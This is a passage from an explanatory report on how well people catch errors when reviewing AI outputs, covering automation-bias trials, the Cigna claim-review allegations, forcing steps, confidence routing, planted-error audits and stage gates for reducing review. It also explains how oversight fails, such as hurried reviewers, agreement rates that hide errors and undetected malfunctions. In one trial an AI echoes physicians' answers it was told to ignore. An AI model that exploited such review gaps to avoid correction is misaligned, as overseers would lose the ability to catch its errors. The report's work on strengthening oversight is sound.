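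Every participant in the trial had taken the course, so it shows that trained physicians can still follow bad advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of a prompt meant to reduce the problem, also included only physicians with AI training.

### Messages sent with the errors still in them

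Physicians in the Pakistani trial could ignore the AI altogether, but someone reviewing an AI-written draft starts from the AI's text, and sending it unchanged is easiest. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of review with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area, who reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

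PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so d was about one-third. Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four faulty drafts, and five caught the error about the sick child. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as a sign of careful review would have counted them as careful.

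Reports from real clinics look more reassuring, but the edits they describe may not have corrected errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use, which suggests that they did not accept drafts uncritically. The drafts were also longer than the clinicians' own replies, so many edits may have been cuts, which could have left any wrong advice in place.

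### Doctors who could see the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether reviewers find more errors as they gain experience with a system and see how its cases turn out. Physicians treated 60 fictional patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

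The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones. Each physician therefore treated about ten fewer "low" patients than "high" ones, which meant about five fewer recoveries. When the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, the correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones.

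In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating this time was zero. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

Part of the explanation may be that physicians in the first experiment saw too few untreated patients to judge what the drug added. They treated so many of the "high" patients that each physician saw only about three go untreated. Because they trusted the label, they didn't collect the evidence against it. Similarly, an agency that opens only flagged claims never sees the fraud its software missed. Having too few untreated patients explains the second experiment less well, because a typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover.

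Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation. Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing else about the disease, the drug or the AI. They may have assumed that someone had validated the system, and might have paid more attention to the results if the researchers had called it experimental. This explains their choices better than their ratings, since the researchers asked about effectiveness after the physicians had seen all 60 results.

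The task was artificial, and the participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors. But learning from experience is in some ways harder in real clinics, where results may arrive months later or go to another department, and patients differ in many ways besides the AI's label. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat, so a survey of reviewers' trust may be a poor way to predict how many errors they will catch.

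### Why reviewers miss errors

The mammography, diagnosis and messaging experiments all included far more errors than a good system would make. The AI was wrong in 30% of the test mammograms, half of the altered set of diagnoses and 22% of the draft messages. Real reviewers may see hundreds of correct outputs between errors, and the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that they will stop looking as closely. Biro and colleagues wrote that their physicians may have suffered a "vigilance decrement" within just 18 messages, because most of the drafts were sound. If reviewers do become less vigilant when errors are rare, d is probably lower in routine work than in experiments, and it may fall further as the AI improves.

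An attentive reviewer may also have good reason to stop overriding an accurate system. Suppose that the AI is right in 99% of cases, that the reviewer working alone would be right in 90%, and that each case has two possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 10,000 cases there will be 90 in which only the reviewer is right and 990 in which only the AI is right. The AI is therefore right in 92% of their 1,080 disagreements. A reviewer who knew this, and knew nothing else about the case, would make the fewest errors by always accepting the AI's answer. That would reduce both w and d to zero, and the review would accomplish nothing.

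A reviewer of a very accurate system therefore needs something besides a second opinion. This could be information that the AI lacks, or knowledge of the kinds of case in which the AI tends to fail. The physicians in the PLOS experiments had very little of either at the start, because the experiments gave them only a label and an outcome.

Errors in fluent text are harder to find because a language model can present a wrong diagnosis as clearly as a right one, whereas many mistakes in human writing come with other signs of trouble, such as a muddled sentence or a gap in the argument. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept machine advice, but found no study that had tested this directly. The time checking takes may matter as much as the style. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same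 reasoning as making one, and a reviewer who is short of time will be tempted to check only whether it sounds reasonable.

Some errors are hard for both the AI and the reviewer to catch. Both can easily miss a faint tumour behind a rib, and an out-of-date medication list will mislead a doctor as readily as the software. The reviewer then agrees with the AI and feels more confident as a result. A reviewer's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to d. Someone who is right in 90% of all cases may be right in only half of those that the AI gets wrong, and then d can't be much above 50%, even if they concentrate fully.

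People and AI models that make different mistakes can correct each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people with AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out. But the study combined many diagnoses, and a lone reviewer who reads the AI's answer first may adopt its mistake.

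### When the pair does worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

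On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two alone, people or AI, by 0.23. Many studies report only the first comparison. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should use AI at all may need only that one, but a hospital deciding whether to keep reviewing an AI's outputs needs the comparison with the AI alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two of the three tasks in a study that used the same set-up for all of them:

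| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the formula can show how much the people's contributions differed. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reduce the error rate from 27% to 10%. In the hotel review task, they must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its errors.

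When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19, but that gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most human review works. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

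The experiments varied enormously, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. They also predate current models. AI has improved a great deal since then and probably now outperforms people in many more tasks, and in tasks where AI outperformed people, combining the two tended to reduce accuracy. Better models could also change how people use them, so the losses may differ from those in the experiments.

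Later trials have had differing results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians would apparently have done much better by copying the model's answers. They may have relied too little on the model, dismissing correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked it the wrong questions. The trial did not test these explanations.

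The largest trial, in Sweden, had a better result. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Sánchez reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancers without raising more false alarms. But the trial had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

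### Allegations of 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

People in an experiment know that researchers are watching and usually have time to read each case. Review at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, was very different, according to a March 2023 report by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum based on internal documents and interviews with former officials. Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis, and turned down claims that did not match. PxDx is simple rule-based software, not AI that learns from data. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the mismatched claims went to Cigna's medical directors.

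According to the documents, those doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

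Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the process did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care, so they did not deny anyone treatment. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* covers Cigna's later response. Patients sued, and the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in one California case repeats the figures of 300,000 claims and 1.2 seconds. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

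The allegations are observational evidence about how a company organised its reviews, and they do not show how many denials were wrong. If the account is accurate, though, d can hardly have been above zero, because a doctor who never opens the file has no information to correct the software with. Even though every denial letter carried a doctor's name, the residual error rate would then equal the software's own.

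Patients' appeals would not have revealed that error rate either, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica describes one appeal by a physician in Maryland. Cigna had refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, saying it was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent reviewer read his records and overturned it seven months after the test.

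## Changes to the review process that help or fail

The Maryland physician won his appeal once a reviewer read his records. Most proposals for improving review try to get reviewers to examine the evidence in every case before they accept the AI's answer. Others direct reviewers to the outputs most likely to be wrong, or measure how many errors reviewers catch. Under the residual-error formula, a change helps if it raises d (the share of AI errors that reviewers correct) without too large an increase in w (the share of correct outputs that they make wrong).

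### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer together with the case, and they may just look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing can have them judge the case first, so that they have their own answer to compare with the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, found that the summaries swayed people most when they came before the reviews. Summaries that came afterwards often changed nobody's opinion.

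*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of forcing steps with AI. In it, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. These three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

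| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% with forcing. If both effects are real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is rough, but many deployed systems are wrong much less often. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

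Judging cases before seeing the AI's answer did not help medically trained participants in one experiment. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's classification and could revise their own. All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten cases, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

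Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, about chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first. Because every AI answer in that block was wrong, these percentages are also values of d. The difference between the groups' patterns over the four blocks was statistically significant, but the 12.5-point gap in the last block is less than twice its standard error. It is therefore safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

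Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a malfunctioning system could therefore go a long time without learning of the problem.

In the group that judged first, initial answers stayed about as accurate in all four blocks, so the participants had not lost the ability to classify heart sounds. They did worse after seeing the AI's answers because they changed some of their correct answers to match. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. That would have been reasonable, given how accurate they were told the AI was.

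The researchers also propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% against 90% for the AI alone, and in the other three they did worse than people judging unaided. An organisation needs to make both comparisons because, if its AI has broken down, reviewers could improve on the AI's answers and still do worse than they would without it.

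The experiment has limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the participants, and nearly half of the sample reported no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Participants saw no patient and had no other clinical information. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, and much faster than most real systems would. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched displays.

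Other experiments have found a benefit from judging before seeing the AI's advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge first, see the AI's advice first, or work without AI. For each classroom scenario, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first got both right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2% respectively.

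*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, using a version of GPT-4 set up for collaborative diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% could have been due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

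The quality of the advice explains part of the disagreement between these studies. In the American trial, GPT-4 alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians gained by following it, and the trial could not measure how well either order protects against bad advice. In the teacher study, half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading, so the step had far more errors to prevent.

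The kind of judgement probably matters too. Yan's trainees had to commit to both an answer and a reason, and could check both against a written scenario. Participants in the heart-sound experiment only classified a sound with one word, so they had little basis for disputing the AI when it disagreed. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied only the kind of judgement.

People who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's can still abandon it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. People can also hold their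 first judgement too firmly. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners who judged first disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16% of cases and made wrong diagnoses as a result.

It is worth asking reviewers why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reread mammograms with AI. Some changed their assessment because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. Requiring reviewers to name the finding behind a change would at least make them look for one.

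### Warnings attached to the advice

Reviewers can keep their usual order of work and get a warning about advice that may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of this by the Lahore group that ran the earlier ChatGPT trial with planted errors. In the second trial, 72 physicians with AI training each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation.

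The light's color depended on the average confidence rating that three language models gave the recommendation. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if the average was 100%. Physicians who saw this nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered about half of that loss, though the two trials used different models and physicians.

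This is one of the more promising results for language-model advice, but the errors may have been unusually easy for the light to flag. The researchers had inserted them into the recommendations, and other capable models could probably recognise many of them. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and models with similar training might make the same mistakes. One of the three rating models was GPT-5.1. If the rating models gave a wrong recommendation a green light, it might be harder to reject than one with no light, much as the 96% figure may have made the failing heart-sound AI harder to doubt. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

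The wording of the AI's advice can also matter. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave people biased AI advice about how to respond to mental health emergencies. People made less biased decisions when the AI only flagged a risk of violence, which left them to decide how to respond, than when it told them what to do, such as call the police.

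### Links from each claim to its source

If every sentence in an AI scribe's note links to the transcript passage it is based on, the reviewer can compare the two in seconds instead of searching. This should help most with hallucinations, because a sentence with no source would stand out and a reversed statement would appear next to the patient's words.

But a link shows only where a claim supposedly came from. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error that can arise when a language model answers from a database: the answer may not match the retrieved evidence, the system may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the database itself may be wrong. A reviewer who follows a link from the answer to the evidence checks only for the first.

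Lee and colleagues built their system for researchers who use a database of foods, chemicals and diseases drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. It shows the evidence before the answer, links relationships taken from papers to the supporting sentences, and lets the user correct what it retrieved. In a first study, five participants used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. Some accepted the answer too readily or trusted the evidence because it looked well organised. Six food researchers then used the full system and traced some faulty answers to errors in the evidence. These small studies describe how people check an answer but do not measure how many more errors the links help people find.

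### Sending reviewers the cases the AI is unsure of

An organisation that cannot review everything can have people check the outputs the AI is least confident about. In the earlier example, the AI gets 500 of 10,000 outputs wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see and spoil 2% of the correct outputs. The table compares full review with two versions of reviewing only the 2,000 lowest-confidence outputs.

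| | AI errors that reviewers see | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Routing, most errors at low confidence | 350 | 210 | 33 | 323 |
| Routing, most errors at high confidence | 150 | 90 | 37 | 447 |

In the better version, routing leaves fewer errors than full review and takes a fifth of the work. Reviewers correct fewer AI errors, but they also see far fewer correct outputs that they could wrongly change. With these values, the 2,000 outputs that people check need to include only just under half of the AI's errors for routing to leave fewer errors than full review.

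Routing does much worse when the AI is confidently wrong. In the last row, nobody looks at 350 of the 500 errors, so the reviewers' records cannot show them. Those records might even look reassuring, because only 7.5% of the checked outputs are wrong, compared with 17.5% in the better version. As with the unflagged benefits claims, people need to check a random sample of the confident outputs before the organisation relies on routing.

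Showing reviewers the AI's confidence helps less than routing, because reviewers still have to decide how to act on it. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who were told the AI's confidence whenever it was low did not do significantly better than those who saw only the suggestion and an explanation.

A better scheme would also consider what people are good at. If an AI is unsure of a case that a person would find equally hard, human review may achieve little. Everett and colleagues describe research in which Wilder and others modelled the strengths and weaknesses of pathologists looking for breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained an AI to perform best where the pathologists did worst, and to learn when to defer to them.

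### Independent second readers

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors, but the benefit also depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. The next table uses the same 10,000 outputs and assumes that every reader corrects 60% of the AI's errors, wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs, and makes mistakes independently of the other readers.

| | AI errors missed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
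|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Two readers, either can change the output | 80 | 376 | 456 |
| Two readers, both must agree to change it | 320 | 4 | 324 |
| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 176 | 11 | 187 |

If either reader can change the output, adding a second reader increases total errors, because each reader makes some correct outputs wrong. If a third person settles disagreements, total errors fall by more than half, and that person reviews only about 600 cases. A hospital that cares mainly about missed tumours might still let either reader recall a patient and accept the false alarms.

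In practice, readers' mistakes are rarely independent, especially if they have all seen the same wrong AI answer. If they miss exactly the same errors and spoil the same correct outputs, all four arrangements leave 390 outputs wrong. To keep their judgements independent, readers should not see each other's answers, and at least one of them should not see the AI's.

An AI acting as the second reader needs the same separation. In the American trial, physicians who judged first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to ignore those answers when making its own assessment. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, compared with 3% where it had not. The physicians may have taken the AI's agreement as independent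 support when it was partly repeating their own ideas. The software can easily prevent this by recording the AI's answer before giving it the physician's.

### Planted errors that measure attention

The calculations so far assume values for d and w that most organisations have never measured. To measure d, an organisation can put outputs with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary queue and count how many they correct. If reviewers correct 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. Measuring w requires outputs already verified as correct. The experiment with AI-drafted messages showed why the organisation should also count corrections rather than edits.

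Researchers have planted errors in many of the experiments described so far, but always in invented cases or artificial tasks. With real patients or claimants, the software would have to stop every planted error from taking effect, even if the reviewer approved it. The errors also have to resemble the ones the AI makes. If they are cruder, reviewers will catch more of them and the estimate of d will be too high. In *VArify*'s first study, Lee and colleagues reversed the meaning of positive and negative links to disease and mixed up which answers belonged to which questions, errors that can produce fluent but wrong answers.

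Reviewers who know that some outputs contain planted errors may stay more alert, which would help with the boredom that sets in when real errors are rare. They may also become too suspicious and spoil more correct outputs, which is another reason to measure w at the same time.

If d fell, the organisation would know that its reviewers had become less attentive, but it cannot use planted errors to detect a decline in the AI itself. Because so few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed the decline, Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. They can monitor results over thousands of cases, whereas a doctor sees only a few at a time.

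### Which changes catch omissions

Several of these changes do little about omissions, because they direct the reviewer's attention to what the AI produced. Links from a note to its transcript, for example, cannot lead a reviewer to a symptom that the scribe left out. Lee and colleagues describe a user of their database who asked why spinach was good for gout. The system recognised gout but not spinach, so it never searched for spinach, and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. They conclude that users cannot verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

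Links from the transcript to the note would help more. Software could display the transcript and highlight every sentence that the note doesn't refer to. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the transcripts that doctors read had about 110 sentences each, and the notes had about 29. If each sentence in a note drew on a different sentence of the transcript, about 81 would be highlighted, and on average about four of those would contain something that the note should have included. The reviewer would still have to find those four, but would have about a quarter less to read.

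Sending reviewers only the cases the software is unsure about can make omissions harder to find. If the software confidently rates an X-ray with a tumour as normal, nobody reviews it. A warning light may prompt a physician to reconsider a whole recommendation, but it does not show what is missing from it. The risk flags that Adam and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because the screen showed nothing when the AI judged the risk of violence to be low.

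Judging first is more useful here if the reviewer examines the whole case before seeing the AI's output. In the British eye-tracking study, readers found far more of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without its prompts. Reading first without prompts would preserve that unaided search, but readers might then drop a correct finding after seeing that the AI had not marked it. A hospital could guard against this by using the AI's output only to add findings to the reader's list, not to remove them, though this would produce more false positives.

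Independent second readers can also find omissions if they work from the source. A second person who reads only the finished note is no more likely than the first to notice a missing symptom. Planted errors can measure how well either arrangement works, as long as some are deletions, such as a drug allergy removed from a note.

### How workload limits all of them

Most of these changes take time. In the American trial, physicians who judged first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That difference could have been due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers left out six participants who did not follow the instructions. Reviewers given an extra step but no extra time will probably spend less time on the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites research suggesting that, under time pressure,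 showing the AI's recommendation first may give a better balance of speed and accuracy.

AI can also increase the number of outputs that need review much faster than an organisation can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

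| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person did about the same amount of detailed review as before, so it covered a shrinking share of the code. Reviewers may have carefully read some of the changes they approved without comment, but they are unlikely to have found twice as much time for that.

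The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it may mean that the automated reviewers caught errors that people would once have found. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and the count misses faults that are discovered later or make the code harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

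Other evidence suggests that the pressure is common in software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said that more code changes needed review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the contributors who automated most heavily, however, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

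He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output. Companies would set targets for how much code people review and how closely, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human approval, and monitor the code that people no longer read.

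## Deciding when to reduce human review

An organisation that plans to let some outputs go ahead without human approval has to decide what evidence would justify that. A complete stage gate specifies what the organisation will measure, what result it requires, who judges the result, and what would return the system to closer review. For software that sorts chest X-rays, a hospital might write gates like these:

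| Move | What the hospital measures | Required result | What sends the software back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial to full review | Missed findings and false positives on local X-rays, according to radiologists who have not seen the AI's output | At least as accurate as ordinary reports | Accuracy below that of ordinary reports |
| Full review to sampled review | Serious errors among X-rays the AI calls normal | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence | More than a set number of serious errors in a month's sample |
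| Sampled review to monitoring alone | Cancers that emerge later in patients the AI cleared | No more than when radiologists read every X-ray | Detection or recall rates outside set limits |

The people who judge whether the AI has passed a gate should not be the ones who benefit if it does. A vendor wants its product to run unsupervised, and a department with a backlog wants to free up its radiologists' time, so the hospital would do better to give the decision to a safety committee that can refuse. It should also set the required result before the data come in, because afterwards it is easy to justify accepting 97% instead of 98%. Passing a gate may also change the hospital's legal position, since some laws tie duties to how autonomously a system acts.

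### What silent trials can justify

The Manchester evaluation of chest X-ray software measured workload well. At the setting that clinicians chose, the software would have flagged roughly 3,000 X-rays in two months, or 50 a day across the seven NHS trusts. Managers could therefore judge, before the software changed any patient's place in the queue, whether radiologists had time to read the flagged X-rays first.

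The estimate that the software would have caught 95.9% of cancers is less certain. Chance could move that figure by about one percentage point either way, and the estimate excludes cancers that radiologists had originally reported as normal. If those made up a tenth of all cancers and the software would have flagged only half of them, its true sensitivity would be 91%. Adding more cases of the original kind would reduce the margin of error but would not correct for this omission.

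Those results could justify letting the software reorder the queue while radiologists still read every X-ray, because a radiologist would still read any X-ray with a cancer the software missed, though later. The results could not justify leaving any X-ray unread. A silent trial also cannot show how reviewers will behave once they see the outputs. It would not have revealed that the British mammogram readers searched less carefully when the AI gave no prompt, because they would have been working without the AI.

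Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials in 2026 and found that their methods and reporting vary widely, so two products that have both "passed a silent trial" may have passed very different tests. Before relying on someone else's trial, a hospital would want to know which software version ran, how staff chose the cases, who decided the right answers, and what happened to images that the software could not process. If the trial excluded those images, the published accuracy applies only to the cases the software could process.

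### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose reviewers check n outputs and find no serious errors. The true error rate is probably not zero, since an AI that makes a serious error once in 500 cases will often get through 250 without one. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

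(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Whether 250 clean cases are enough therefore depends on how much harm an error would cause. Few hospitals would mind if 1.2% of appointment reminders were badly worded, but it would be unacceptable if 1.2% of prescriptions were dangerous.

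A gate that allows no errors will also stop many good systems. In the Manchester estimates, about six of 10,800 unflagged X-rays contained a cancer, a rate of 0.06%. A system with that rate meets a limit of 0.1%, yet it would have only a 19% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. The hospital can allow for errors by checking more cases. To stay under the same bound, it needs about 4,700 cases with one serious error and about 6,300 with two. It has to choose the number in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the figures look acceptable.

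The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share d, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). At the 60% detection rate used in earlier examples, 250 cases with no errors found are consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only one-third of errors, and at that detection rate the bound rises to 3.6%.

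Finally, the bound applies only to the mix of cases that people checked. If ten of 250 clean cases concerned blood thinners, the hospital would have only those ten as evidence about blood thinners, and ten clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

### Agreement is not correctness

Most gates do not count errors directly. They count how often reviewers agree with the AI, which is cheaper because the reviewers are already looking at the cases. With e for the AI's error rate, d for the share of errors that reviewers correct and w for the share of correct outputs that they spoil, the agreement rate is:

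agreement = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × w

Agreement goes up when the AI makes fewer errors, but it also goes up when reviewers catch fewer of them. Here are two deployments that face a gate of 98%:

| | AI error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 1% | 60% | 2% | 97.4% |
| Less accurate AI, hurried reviewers | 5% | 10% | 0% | 99.5% |

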